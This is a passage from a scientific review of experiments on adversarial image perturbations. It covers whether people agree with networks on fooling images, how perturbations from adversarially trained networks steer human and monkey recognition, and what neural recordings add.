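| Fooling images: the network's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Fooling images: 48 labels | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| The same, but the question was "What is this?" | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Images like television static: match one of eight to a label | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
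| Perturbed digits: nine possible wrong digits | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a perturbed patch | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Objects with perturbed surfaces | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

The tasks with 48 labels show the difference most clearly. Someone guessing at random on 48 pictures would match the network once on average. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with at least two matches as agreeing with the network, plus half of those with exactly one. If everyone guessed at random, 26% would get two or more matches and 37% exactly one, so about 45% would count as agreeing. The actual figures of 88% and 90% are well above that, so the agreement is real. But none of the 335 participants in the two experiments matched the network on even half the pictures.

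A blog post, *An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019*, applied a stricter test to the first experiment. It counted a person or picture only if agreement was further above 50% than chance would likely produce. This lowered the share of people counted from 98% to 81.2% and the share of pictures from 94% to 85.4%.

### Where the agreement comes from

Agreement with the network also varied greatly between images. When people chose from 48 labels, agreement was at or below chance on 21 of the 48 fooling images. It was highest for a few images that look like the object named by the label, such as one labelled "chainlink fence". For at least three quarters of the images, the label people chose most often was not the network's. Dujmović and colleagues concluded that people were mostly using general features, such as colour or curvature, to eliminate unlikely answers.

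If so, agreement should fall when several of the answers fit those features. The researchers tested this with ten of the fooling images and 200 people. One image, which the network labels "volcano", contains a fluorescent orange curve. Half the participants chose between the network's label and three random ones, and agreed with the network 49.8% of the time. The other half chose between labels that all suited the image, which for the orange curve were "volcano", "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". They agreed with the network 28.5% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The network had chosen from a thousand labels, including all of these, and had over 99% confidence in its choice.

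Four more experiments varied the images:

- For each of ten categories, the researchers took the fooling images that other people had rated most and least like the category. Agreement was well above chance for the first set and below chance for the second, though the network was equally confident about both.
- Fooling images for a network that reads digits produced agreement close to the chance level of 10%, compared with 26% for images that fool networks trained on photographs. For the noisiest digit images, agreement was no better than chance.
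- The researchers made their own images resembling television static and asked people which of three contained a given object. Agreement was at chance overall, and no single image did significantly better.
- They chose 20 images on which at least nine out of ten networks gave the same label. People agreed with the networks more than chance when the other labels were random, but less than chance when the other labels suited the image.

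The last result bears on a conjecture by Zhou and Firestone. They propose that people will tend to judge that an adversarial image resembles its target category if it has visible noise and works on many systems that recognise ordinary objects as well as people do. The 20 images had visible patterns and worked on at least nine of the ten networks, yet people usually preferred a label other than the target. This doesn't necessarily refute the conjecture, because the networks included old and small ones that don't match human accuracy on ordinary photographs. The conjecture also doesn't specify which alternatives people should have when they judge the resemblance, and the choice of alternatives clearly affects their answer.

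Dujmović and colleagues could be criticized for choosing tempting competing labels. In the last experiment, they first asked 20 people what the images looked like and used the replies to select the alternatives. With a thousand labels available, it isn't surprising that they could find three that people liked at least as much as the network's. Agreement below chance therefore means that the features the network used didn't point people to one particular object, as they did the network. People may still have seen those features.

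People agreed with each other about these images more than they agreed with the networks, which suggests that they were interpreting the images in a similar way and not just guessing. Reznik and colleagues later found the same pattern with adversarially trained networks and more natural-looking pictures.

Zhou and Firestone doubt that people could decipher the most famous adversarial example, a panda that a network labels a gibbon after a change too faint to see. They argue that this failure may reflect the limits of the eye more than any difference in how people and networks recognise objects. Dujmović and colleagues reply that eyesight can't be the main explanation for their own results, because people could see the patterns both in the images they matched to the network's label and in those they didn't, and the same algorithm made both.

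### Predicting an answer and seeing an object

Even perfect agreement in the guessing task wouldn't show that people see what the network reports. Someone who clearly sees a 4 might notice a few stray marks and guess that a machine would classify it as a 9. In the experiment with perturbed digits, participants had to reason this way because the digit they saw wasn't among the possible answers. The blog post makes a similar point: people who know the machine has made a mistake look for its cause rather than for what the picture shows.

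The photographs with a perturbed patch have a different problem. The patch covers about 2% of the picture and, according to the paper that introduced this attack, sometimes looks like a miniature version of the target. A participant who notices something like a tiny milk can in the corner of a photograph of a train can guess that the network answered "milk can" without making any error about the train.

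Zhou and Firestone tried to remove the guessing by asking another group "What is this?" about the fooling images, without mentioning a machine. Average agreement with the network was 10.0%, almost the same as the earlier group's 10.1%. They take this as evidence that people's own classifications agree with the network's. But participants still had to choose one of 48 labels, including the network's, and couldn't answer that the image was just a pattern. One would expect similar results if both groups picked the label that fitted best.

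Zhou and Firestone accept that their participants probably didn't recognise most of the images in the ordinary sense. They distinguish looking like something from appearing to be it. A cloud, for example, can look like a dog without anyone thinking it is one. Networks that must always choose a label can't express this difference, and neither could the participants. Asking people to name the images without offering labels would better test what they see, but Zhou and Firestone doubt that people would easily arrive at the network's answers that way.

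## Experiments with perturbations made by adversarially trained networks

Perturbations made with adversarially trained networks change people's answers far more than perturbations made with standard networks do. In the main experiment, researchers altered photographs of animals, and about 60% of answers named a different animal that the researchers had chosen in advance.

A standard network responds to many faint patterns that people ignore, and an attack on it can succeed using those patterns alone. Adversarial training teaches a network to keep its answer when those patterns appear. Attackers can still fool the trained network, but they need larger changes, and people can often see something recognizable in them. Gaziv and colleagues reasoned that if these networks respond to much the same things as people do, and still have adversarial examples, then people should have undiscovered ones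 too, and the networks could help find them. Recordings from monkey visual cortex also suggested this.

### Steering people towards a chosen animal

The photographs came from nine categories: dogs, cats, frogs, turtles, birds, primates, fish, crabs and insects. A program altered each photograph in nine ways, once without a target category and once toward each of the other eight categories. It found these perturbations using four versions of the network ResNet-50. One was a standard network, and the other three had gone through adversarial training with L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. The budget for altering the photographs was set separately, and the researchers were mainly interested in L2 norms up to 30.

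The researchers recruited 119 people online. Each person pressed a button in the centre of the screen, saw a picture there for 200 milliseconds, and then chose from nine category buttons with no time limit. The picture covered about 6 degrees of the visual field, and no mask followed it.

Each session also included ten trials with a plain blue circle or triangle, which an attentive person would always get right. These trials allowed the researchers to correct for lapses. If someone ignores the picture on a share γ of trials and picks one of the nine buttons at random, and would otherwise give a certain answer with probability p, the observed share of that answer is

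p′ = p(1 − γ) + γ/9, and therefore p = (p′ − γ/9) / (1 − γ)

The supplement to *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, the paper's conference version, gives an average lapse rate of 4.9% and a median of zero. At the average rate, the correction would raise an observed 60% only to about 63%.

| Change to the photograph | Result at an L2 norm of 30 |
|---|---|
| None | 11.6% of answers wrong |
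| Random noise | 13.4% wrong |
| Standard network, untargeted | Hardly any extra errors |
| Standard network, targeted | No shift towards the target |
| Blend with a photograph of the target category | No shift towards the target |
| Adversarially trained network, untargeted | About 90% wrong |
| Adversarially trained network, targeted | About 60% chose the target |

The last two rows are for the network trained with a budget of 3, which worked best overall. Training with a budget of 1 or 10 made the perturbations less effective, though those from the budget-10 network could still steer people reliably.

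The 90% figure might only mean that the untargeted perturbations made the animals unrecognisable, since someone guessing among nine buttons would be wrong 89% of the time. The targeted result is much stronger evidence that people saw a different animal, because a guess would hit the target only 11% of the time. If people either recognised the target or guessed, they must have recognised it on about 55% of trials to choose it on 60%.

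These percentages are averages over pictures and people. Some pictures had answers from only two participants, so we can't tell from this experiment whether 60% of the pictures steered everyone or every picture steered 60% of people.

The researchers compared the network's perturbations with simple blends. They mixed a random photograph of, say, a crab into a photograph of a dog until the change reached the size limit. Typical ImageNet photographs are about 130 apart in L2 norm, so a change with a norm of 30 mixes in about 23% of the crab picture. People didn't answer "crab" when shown these blends, but they often did when shown images that the network had changed by no larger an amount.

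Perturbations made by standard networks had almost no effect, but this doesn't contradict the small biases that Veerabadran and colleagues measured. An experiment in which only a hundred or so participants name clear photographs of animals could easily miss effects that small.

### Other starting pictures, targets and viewing times

The perturbations also worked on pictures from outside the original collection. At a norm of 30, people chose the target 51% of the time when the starting pictures showed the same nine animals, and 55% of the time when they were arbitrary photographs from the internet and social media.

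The figure rose to 70% when the starting picture was pure random noise, but Gaziv and colleagues note that the results for some targets often looked unconvincing. Participants had to press one of nine buttons, so they could answer "frog" for an image that only vaguely resembled a frog if it resembled the other eight animals even less. This may also explain some of the 60% for real photographs.

In another test, the researchers chose nine new target animals, including koalas, octopuses and zebras. They averaged the network's internal responses to 60 pictures of each animal, then altered a photograph until the network's response to it was close to that average, which avoided training a new classifier. This succeeded less often than the original method, but people's answers still followed the targets. The researchers also aimed at two categories at once, such as frog and bird, and often produced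 an image in which people could recognise features of both.

To test whether the effect depended on a brief glance, Gaziv and colleagues varied the viewing time from 17 to 800 milliseconds for untargeted perturbations with a norm of 20. The effect was about the same from 100 to 800 milliseconds. The longest time allows a second or third look, but someone who studied the picture for a minute might notice that something was wrong.

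People were less sensitive to the perturbations than the networks were. The researchers compared people with a second network of the same design, trained from a different random starting point, because the network used to guide the search was bound to be unusually vulnerable. People typically needed perturbations about twice as large as this second network did before their answers changed as often.

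A later paper, *L-WISE* (2024), describes a programme that used adversarially trained networks to help people learn unfamiliar categories of images. A network predicted how difficult each picture would be, and training began with the easy ones. The programme also enhanced the pictures with perturbations, which became smaller as training went on. People who learned this way finished training sooner and were more accurate on unaltered test pictures. Because the programme combined both methods, this result alone can't show how much the perturbations contributed, but it suggests that these networks have learned something about what people find easy to recognise.

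### How large the changes are

The next table puts the perturbation budgets from different experiments on one scale, using the image size in Gaziv and colleagues' experiment, 224 by 224 pixels (150,528 values). Under an L∞ limit, the L2 norm is largest when every value changes by the full amount. The last column gives the root-mean-square change per value if the perturbation uses its whole budget.

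| Change | L2 norm | Average change, out of 255 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Limit in the crocodile conjecture of Wichmann and Geirhos (L∞ 0.01) | at most 3.9 | about 2.5 |
| Usual limit for CIFAR-10, applied to a picture of this size (L∞ 8/255) | at most 12 | 8 |
| Largest budget in the side-by-side comparisons by Veerabadran and colleagues (L∞ 16/255) | at most 24 | 16 |
| Main budget of Gaziv and colleagues | 30 | 20 |
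| Cat, snake and vegetable pictures of Elsayed and colleagues (L∞ 32/255) | at most 49 | 32 |
| Difference between two typical ImageNet photographs | about 130 | 85 |
| Difference between an all-black and an all-white picture | 388 | 255 |

Gaziv and colleagues' budget is nearly eight times the most that the crocodile conjecture allows, so their results don't refute it.

Within an L2 norm of 30, the program could leave nine tenths of the picture alone and change every value in the remaining tenth by a quarter of the full range, or 64 steps, which is enough to redraw an animal's face. Gaziv and colleagues also tried L∞ limits of comparable overall size, and the pictures seemed to change about as much, though they judged this by eye and didn't test people. So the effect probably doesn't depend on concentrating the changes in one place.

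The results do refute the belief that people's answers are stable under every change with an L2 norm of up to 30. Random noise of that size causes hardly any extra errors, and many researchers had assumed that other changes of the same size would be harmless too. The results therefore support part of the argument for hidden failures, namely that people's answers can change close to ordinary photographs, in directions that random noise almost never takes but a directed search can find.

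Elsayed and colleagues allowed larger changes, used similar pairs of categories and showed the pictures for less time, yet their perturbations raised people's error rates by only a few percentage points. The size of the perturbations alone therefore doesn't explain the large effects in this experiment. The main difference was the network that guided the search, as Gaziv and colleagues confirmed by comparing networks with the same limit on perturbation size.

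### Whether the picture now shows something else

If a program turns a picture of a dog into a picture of a crab, people who answer "crab" are correct. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019) raise this problem in *Controversial stimuli* for any attack that is allowed to make large changes to an image. People and the network may agree about what the altered image shows, in which case it is a valid example of the new category and the attack has failed.

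Several results fit this objection. A norm of 30 is large enough to change what a picture shows, since Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple using a perturbation with a norm of only 19. They also cite a perturbation with an L∞ norm of 16/255 that made a cat look like a print on a shower curtain.

The experiment that started from random noise supports the same conclusion. Noise contains no animal to disguise, so when people saw a frog in the perturbed image, the frog must have come from the perturbation. A program that can draw a frog on noise can presumably also draw one over a picture of a dog.

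Even the stable effect from 100 to 800 milliseconds fits the objection. More time should make no difference if the picture really does look like a crab, whereas one might expect some people to correct themselves if they were misreading it.

The most detailed evidence comes from Bartoldson and colleagues, who tested people on attacked CIFAR-10 pictures with an L∞ limit of 8/255. They ran the standard set of attacks on their record-holding network and collected the 2,629 of 10,000 pictures that it got wrong. Three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled these pictures, marking each answer as high or low confidence. The three people labelled the attacked versions before the clean ones, so they couldn't rely on having seen the originals.

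On average, the people were right on about 64% of the attacked pictures, and GPT-4 was right on 44%. The people's average accuracy was 25% lower than on the clean versions, and each of the three did at least 21% worse.

The researchers then classed a picture as valid if at least two of the four labellers gave the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 pictures were valid and 727 were not. In 39% of the invalid pictures, or about 280, most of the labellers gave the same wrong answer as the network. The researchers call these pictures "deceptive" and say that they clearly show an object of the wrong category. They call the rest "ambiguous" because no object is clear.

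About one in 35 CIFAR-10 test pictures therefore became deceptive, even though the attack was aimed at a network and any wrong answer counted as success. This estimate is rough because the three labellers knew what the study was about, and some of the pictures may have been unclear from the start, since people also made errors on the clean versions. CIFAR-10 pictures also contain little detail that could correct a false impression.

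Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that a fair test of networks should leave out the invalid pictures. Doing so raises their network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%. It also raises their estimate for people from 90.46% to 96.46%, assuming people would correctly classify every picture that the network did. They point out that neither human figure measures how people would do against attacks aimed at people, because these attacks were aimed at the network.

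### What survives the objection

The objection is a good reason not to say that the steered pictures "fooled" people, but the result is just as surprising, because the objection doesn't explain why these particular changes make a dog look like a crab. Random noise with the same norm doesn't have this effect, and neither does mixing in 23% of a real photograph of a crab. Which changes of that size "really" change the picture depends on how human vision works, and nobody knew that such small changes could do this to so many photographs.

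Tramèr and colleagues define a quantity that both sides can accept. For a picture x with the label y, it is the size of the smallest change that gives the picture another recognisable label:

ε*(x) = the smallest ‖Δ‖ for which O(x + Δ) is neither y nor "unrecognisable"

Here O is again the label that people give. The targeted results show that ε* is at most 30 for many ordinary photographs, much less than one might have guessed from the blending results. A better search could find a smaller change. ε* is also the distance that matters for the crocodile conjecture, apart from the choice of norm and target.

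The objection matters more for the comparison with standard networks. A network that labels an elephant a clock fails to recognize an elephant that people can plainly see. For the steered pictures, nobody has shown that people are missing a dog that is still in plain view. Researchers could test this by giving people unlimited time and asking them to list every animal they see. If they eventually found the dog, their first answer would look like a mistake. If they never found it, the picture would have changed in every way that matters to them. Gaziv and colleagues' participants could choose only one animal, so their answers can't settle whether the dog was still there to be seen.

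### Pictures that make the networks disagree

If adversarially trained networks processed images the way people do, they would be excellent tools for finding failures in human vision. Testing this properly requires images that the networks label differently, because most networks label ordinary photographs correctly using the same easy cues.

Golan and colleagues introduced controversial stimuli for this purpose. A controversial stimulus is an image that one network confidently puts in category a while another confidently puts it in category b. In its simplest form, the score that the search maximises is

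controversy(x) = min { p_A(a | x), p_B(b | x) }

where p_A and p_B are the two networks' probabilities. The score is high only if both networks are confident. At least one of them must then be wrong, whichever standard of correctness we choose, so the search can run without a person deciding what the picture shows. People judge only the finished images.

Golan and colleagues searched for images that two networks would classify differently, starting each search from random noise. They did this for handwritten digits and for CIFAR-10 categories. Participants rated how likely it was that each category was present, and could give every category a low rating. The images on which two standard networks disagreed usually looked like nothing recognizable. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, with 60 participants, the adversarially trained networks predicted people's ratings better than the standard ones. A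 network that had also learned which pictures are likely to occur did even better across the full set of images, which included some ordinary pictures. No network predicted a participant's ratings as well as the average of the other participants' ratings did.

When two adversarially trained networks disagreed, though, the images were often unrecognisable. Such images show that people and the networks differ, but not which categories people would choose if they recognised something. Reznik and colleagues avoided this problem by using an image generator, so all their images contain something that looks like an object. They tested four leading adversarially trained networks against each other in all six possible pairs. The targets came from four animal categories and four vehicle categories, such as lion and race car. Participants chose between the two networks' answers.

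| Network | Agreement with people on images built to split it from another network |
|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 51.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 50.8% |
| Swin-L | 49.3% |
| ViT-B | 48.6% |
| Majority of the other participants, on the same images | 85.0% to 86.8% |

The average of the four network figures had to be about 50%, because the two networks gave opposite answers on every image and the participant had to agree with one of them. More importantly, no network stood out. Reznik and colleagues simulated a case in which one of the four matched people's judgements as well as the measured disagreement between people allows. That network would have agreed with participants on 85.5% to 87.9% of trials.

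Unclear images don't explain the result. When participants said they were certain, most of the others agreed with them about 93% of the time, but the networks' answers still matched theirs only 48% to 53% of the time. A finer measure that accounted for the confidence of both people and networks showed a weak match for ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L and no reliable match for the other two.

### Why the two results are compatible

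These results seem to conflict with those of Gaziv and colleagues, whose networks steered people successfully. Differences between the networks may partly explain this. Gaziv and colleagues got their main results from networks trained against L2 perturbations, and found that networks trained with L∞ limits steered people much less well. Reznik and colleagues tested only networks trained with an L∞ limit of 4/255.

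The pictures also differed, in that nothing kept the generated images close to a photograph. Adversarial training doesn't directly constrain how a network responds to images far from any photograph, so a network could respond as people do to images near photographs but differently to others.

The searches also had different aims. Suppose a network recognises lions partly by cues that people and other networks use, such as the outline of a mane, and partly by cues that only it responds to. An attack on this network alone can use both kinds, and people will notice whenever it uses a mane. But a mane is little help in a search for an image that this network classifies as a lion and another classifies as a race car, because it would push both networks towards "lion". That search has to rely on cues that the networks don't share, and people may not respond to those either.

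This would also explain why the four networks did better on images built to make other pairs disagree, and why the 17 other adversarially trained networks matched people more often than chance. In both cases, the networks would have shared some cues with people, and nobody had searched for the cues peculiar to those networks.

### Searching for human failures with an imperfect guide

A misleading network can waste a researcher's time, but when a perturbation changes people's answers, to "crab" for example, those answers are the evidence, however badly the network does on other images. Reznik and colleagues' results therefore don't weaken the finding that ε* is at most 30 for many photographs.

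They do weaken any conclusion from a search that finds nothing. Suppose a network generates a thousand perturbations with an L2 norm of 3.9 and none of them affects people. People might be stable at that size, or the perturbations might have been in the wrong directions. A confident prediction from one network does little to show which is true, since each of the four networks was confident about images on which it did no better than chance. The search would also miss failures peculiar to one observer.

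The same problem may explain part of the gap between people and networks. People needed about twice the perturbation that a second network did, perhaps because human vision is more robust, or perhaps because part of each perturbation changed cues that only networks use. If the second explanation accounted for the whole gap, a perfect guide might achieve with a norm of 15 what now takes 30. A norm of 15 would still be almost four times the limit in the crocodile conjecture. This is a rough guess, because a better guide might also find directions to which people are more sensitive than any network is.

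It isn't clear that making networks more robust would make them better guides. Bartoldson and colleagues expect that as networks approach human robustness, ordinary attacks on them will produce more images that fool people, and they warn that someone could misuse this. But across Reznik and colleagues' 17 other networks, those with higher scores under attack did not agree with people more. Such a relationship would be hard to detect with so few networks, and the images were very different from the slightly changed ones that Bartoldson and colleagues had in mind. In Gaziv and colleagues' experiment, the network trained with a budget of 10 disrupted people's answers less at each budget than the one trained with 3, so training with a larger budget can make a network a worse guide. Reznik and colleagues suggest trying networks that learn what pictures of each category look like as well as how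 to label them, since such networks predicted people's judgments best in Golan and colleagues' experiments. Nobody has yet tested whether these networks match people's categories better on images as varied as ImageNet's.

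## What recordings from monkey visual cortex add

Some neurons late in a monkey's visual pathway change their firing sharply in response to image perturbations that people can hardly detect. It isn't known whether perturbations that small change what the monkey sees, because the experiments that used them recorded only neural activity. Larger perturbations designed from such recordings have changed the answers of both monkeys and people.

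Nobody can compute a gradient through a brain, but recordings provide a partial substitute. Researchers show a monkey many pictures, measure how strongly its neurons fire, and train a network to predict the firing from the pixels. They then use the network's gradient to find a perturbation and test it on the same neurons. The network only approximates those neurons, but it was trained on recordings from the brain being tested, and the researchers can correct its errors.

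Firing rates also show changes that don't appear in forced-choice answers. A person may answer "dog" both for a clear picture of a dog and for one that looks slightly like a cat, while a neuron might fire 40 times a second for the first and 60 for the second.

### Making human faces look like monkey faces

Yuan and colleagues recorded from 22 neurons in one macaque's inferior temporal cortex, from an area that responds much more strongly to faces than to other objects. They fitted a standard network to these responses, then altered 40 photographs of human faces until the network's predicted responses resembled those to monkey faces. Their largest perturbations changed pixel values by about 10 steps out of 255 (root mean square), half the size of those in the main experiment that steered people between animals.

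The researchers also trained a simple classifier to tell human faces from monkey faces using only the neurons' firing. It correctly classified 97% of unaltered human faces, but it classified 32% of the most strongly altered ones as monkey faces. In two other monkeys, whose neurons were not used to design the perturbations, the error rates on these altered faces were 35% and 38%.

Control changes of the same size had much less effect in the first monkey. The rate was 7% for blending in a real monkey face, 3% for random noise, and 0% for perturbations from the network without the fit to neurons. The neurons still responded to the altered pictures as faces, since a second classifier separated 98% of these pictures from other objects.

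Two other monkeys had learned to sort human and monkey faces by touching a button. One chose "monkey" for 56% of the most strongly altered human faces and the other for 46%, although they made mistakes on only about 5% of unaltered pictures. People who saw the altered faces for one second chose "monkey" 24% of the time, compared with 3% for unaltered human faces. The 24% comes from only four people, because each participant saw only one size of perturbation and the researchers analysed only the 40 participants, of the 73 who completed the task, who scored above 95% on unaltered pictures.

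One monkey then practised on altered faces for a month and was rewarded for choosing the original category. Its error rate on new altered human faces fell from 48% to 10%, so the pictures still contained enough information to recover the original category. The monkey may have come to see a human face, or it may have learned to notice the perturbation and choose the opposite of what the face looked like.

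The later version of the paper, *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation*, tests larger perturbations, with average changes of 14 to 28 steps. It reports recordings from two monkeys and tests behaviour only in people. At the largest size, perturbations from the neuron-fitted network led people to answer "monkey" for 64% of human faces, but the classifier applied to the monkeys' neural recordings labelled only 19% as monkeys. This effect on neurons was smaller than in the first version, even though the average change was nearly three times as large, so the earlier neural figures may not be typical.

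Fitting a network to neurons was also worthwhile only for this one task. When the researchers tried to make monkey faces look human, or noise look like a face, simply blending the image with a real human face worked at least as well on people.

People misclassified half the human faces after an average change of about 27 steps, whereas standard networks did so after about 1.5. The true gap is probably smaller, because the researchers had the exact gradients of the networks but not those of the human visual system.

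### How sensitive a single site is

Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, studied much smaller perturbations. They recorded from 21 sites in one monkey's inferior temporal cortex, where each electrode picked up several neighbouring neurons. For a picture x and an L2 budget ε, they measured a site's sensitivity as

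s(x, ε) = max over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε of |r(x + δ) − r(x)| / σ

where r is the site's response and σ is the standard deviation of its responses to ordinary pictures. A sensitivity of 1 means that some allowed perturbation shifts the response by one standard deviation. Dividing by σ allows a comparison with units in a network, whose outputs have no natural scale.

The perturbation budgets ranged from 1 to 10. The researchers started with an adversarially trained network and repeated the search over six days, retraining the network on the monkey's responses as they went. At a budget of 1, the perturbations on the last day had 2.7 times the effect of those on the second day. They also affected the neurons more than random noise or blends with other pictures did.

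The recording sites were about a tenth as sensitive as units near the output of a standard ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than the corresponding units in two adversarially trained networks. The sites' true sensitivity may be higher, since the attack on them relied on an imperfect model while the attack on the networks used exact gradients.

A perturbation budget of 1 is too small to turn a single black pixel white. Guo and colleagues showed 50 people pairs of pictures for a tenth of a second each and asked whether they were identical. With perturbations of this size, people were right 51% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

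Slightly larger perturbations could overturn a site's apparent preference for a category. With a budget of about 4 on average, a perturbed picture from the category that a site responded to least could drive it as strongly as pictures from its preferred category. With a budget of 10, such perturbed pictures produced an average of 310 spikes a second, compared with 216 for pictures from the preferred category. Yet the perturbed pictures usually didn't look like the preferred category.

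An L2 norm of 4 is close to the most that the crocodile conjecture allows, although Guo and colleagues did not limit the change to each pixel value. A change of roughly that size can make a neuron respond to a dog as if it were something else. The researchers didn't test whether the monkey would still see a dog.

### Steering several sites at once

A perturbation aimed at one recording site may also affect its neighbours. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) tried to control the activity of both the target site and its neighbours. They made new recordings in six experiments with three monkeys, usually from about ten sites at a time. On the first day, they fitted an adversarially trained network to the sites' responses to at least 10,000 pictures. On the second, they showed the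 monkey new pictures with and without perturbations.

Write Δ for the list of changes in the sites' responses, u for the intended direction of change (a list of length 1), and n for the number of sites. The two quantities of interest are

intended shift = Δ · u

unintended shift = ‖Δ − (Δ · u)u‖ / √(n − 1)

If the aim is to raise the response at only the first site, the intended shift is the change in that site's response, and the unintended shift summarises the changes at all the other sites. The researchers rescaled the responses so that their standard deviation across ordinary pictures is 1 in every direction.

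The intended shift was typically 2.7 standard deviations, about two and a half times the unintended one. A site's normal range covers about four standard deviations. The network predicted larger and cleaner effects than the monkeys showed, but it predicted fairly well which directions of shift would be easiest to produce. The method also worked on sequences of picture fragments that imitated a monkey looking around a scene.

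The researchers limited the predicted unintended shift rather than the size of the pixel changes, so these results can't be compared on the same scale as the L2 budgets above. They describe the changes as nearly imperceptible, but judged this by eye. The monkeys also had no recognition task that could show a change in what they saw.

### Good predictions and poor control

The choice of network matters for neurons, as it did for people. *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* (Prince, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared a standard ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained version. After fitting, both predicted neurons' responses to natural pictures about equally well. The researchers then used each network to make pictures that should raise or lower a site's firing by set amounts, and recorded the responses from five sites in each of two monkeys.

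| Correlation between intended and actual firing | Standard network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| First monkey | 0.47 | 0.86 |
| Second monkey | 0.31 | 0.71 |

They also made controversial stimuli, for which one network predicted strong firing and the other weak firing. *Talk at VSS2025 Symposium Model-optimized stimuli* (Wang, 2025) reports that pictures for which only the standard network predicted strong firing reduced the neurons' firing.

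Wang (2025) describes the group's larger experiment in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*. It used ten networks and new recordings from five monkeys, including sites in earlier visual areas. Adversarially trained networks again gave the most consistent control. Prince and others in the group published a fuller study in 2026. Reznik and colleagues cite it as showing the same advantage, but caution that such control needs only a partial match between a network and a brain.

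Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, explain how two networks can predict equally well but differ so much in control. Fine detail varies little across natural pictures, so a fitted model can give it the wrong weight without making noticeably worse predictions.

For example, a neuron's response might equal a coarse feature a and ignore a fine feature b. Across natural pictures, the standard deviation is 1 for a and 0.01 for b. If a model predicts a + 5b, its predictions will have a correlation above 0.998 with the neuron's responses. But the model's gradient points mostly along b, so a step of length 1 along the gradient raises the prediction by 5.1 and the neuron's response by only 0.2. With the right weights, the same length of step would raise the response by 1. Errors like this may also partly explain why standard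 networks are such poor guides to perturbations that affect people.

McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes*, studied the same problem using existing fMRI data from four people. A local coding axis is the direction in which a small change to a picture alters a response most. They fitted networks to data from brain areas that respond to faces, bodies and places, then attacked the fitted models with perturbations limited to an L2 norm of 5. The models predicted the brain data about equally well, but perturbations that strongly affected one standard model had little effect on others. Perturbations from adversarially trained models transferred better, and larger ones visibly added or removed features such as faces.

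McNeal and Ratan Murty conclude that adversarially trained models capture the brain's own axes better, but say that new experiments must test this. Agreement among those models is weak evidence by itself, because they all had the same ResNet-50 design and similar training. McNeal and Ratan Murty also assume that a good model of the brain shouldn't respond much to changes that people can't see. Guo and colleagues' recordings cast doubt on that assumption for small groups of neurons, though fMRI averages over far more of them. Prince and colleagues' monkey experiments better support the conclusion, because they tested the networks' predictions on real neurons.

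### From a changed response to a changed percept

Recognition depends on many neurons together, which can protect it from a change in one. Suppose a later area averages the responses of 1,000 neurons, and each response varies independently across pictures with a standard deviation of 1. The average has a standard deviation of about 0.03. Shifting one neuron's response by 3 moves the average by 0.003, about a tenth of that standard deviation.

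Pooling doesn't protect against a perturbation that shifts all the neurons slightly in the same direction. If each moves by 0.1, the average also moves by 0.1, which is about three times its standard deviation. The four-pixel sum works the same way. The figures would differ for real neurons, whose responses are correlated, but the example shows why we can't infer from sensitivity at single sites how easily the whole population can mislead the animal. Gaziv and colleagues controlled about ten sites in a region with some 10 million neurons.

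Guo and colleagues suggest that the population of neurons, or a later area, may correct the error. The brain may not need a correction if later areas ignore the kind of change that the perturbation causes. Gaziv and colleagues similarly propose that many patterns of activity in inferior temporal cortex may correspond to nearly the same percept. Guo and colleagues also raise the possibility that primate recognition is fragile, and that behavioural experiments haven't yet tested the right perturbations.

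Activity in this region can influence behaviour. In *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (2025), researchers used a model to choose where to electrically stimulate high-level visual cortex, and the stimulation changed two monkeys' choices in a recognition task. But the same stimulation can have different effects. *How does the macaque brain detect optogenetic perturbation of inferotemporal neurons?* describes earlier work in which monkeys had to detect direct stimulation of these neurons. How well they did depended on the picture they were viewing, and they did worst with no picture. One explanation the researchers considered is that the neurons fire but the extra activity is too weak for later areas to detect.

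The later results from Yuan and colleagues show how much the responses of monkey neurons can differ from people's answers. One of their methods used CycleGAN, a network trained to turn human faces into monkey faces. It was the most successful at changing how the classifier labeled the neurons' responses, with a success rate of 21%, but it was much less effective on people than the neuron-fitted method. When the researchers turned CycleGAN's changes upside down, the classifier still labeled 16% of the faces as monkeys, although people didn't see them that way. Across individual pictures, the effects on monkey neurons and on people were positively correlated, so the recordings do carry information about what people will see. However, the recordings covered only a few neurons in two monkeys, a different species from the people who gave the answers.

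A direct test would measure recognition of images with the small perturbations that Guo and colleagues used. They propose going further by repeating their search with behavioural responses instead of neural firing, using each round of answers to guide the next. That would be slow, because their neural search used about 100,000 recorded responses and a choice between two buttons gives less information than a firing rate.

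## Whether people notice that they are uncertain

Experiments with adversarial images have mostly recorded which answer people chose, and hardly any have measured how sure people were. Someone who calls a dog a crab may be certain, or may suspect that something is wrong and press "crab" because no other button fits better. The difference matters because only someone in doubt has a reason to check. In ordinary conditions people tend to be less sure when they are wrong, but researchers know several ways to make them less accurate without making them less confident.

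### Two observers with the same score

Perceptual uncertainty is the extent to which visual evidence fits more than one interpretation. Confidence is an observer's estimate of the chance that their answer is right. An observer can fail to notice that the evidence is ambiguous. The split votes in CIFAR-10H, for example, show that some small pictures fit both "cat" and "dog", but each voter may have felt sure.

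Observers are well calibrated if their average confidence equals the share of their answers that are right. Their metacognitive sensitivity is how well their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

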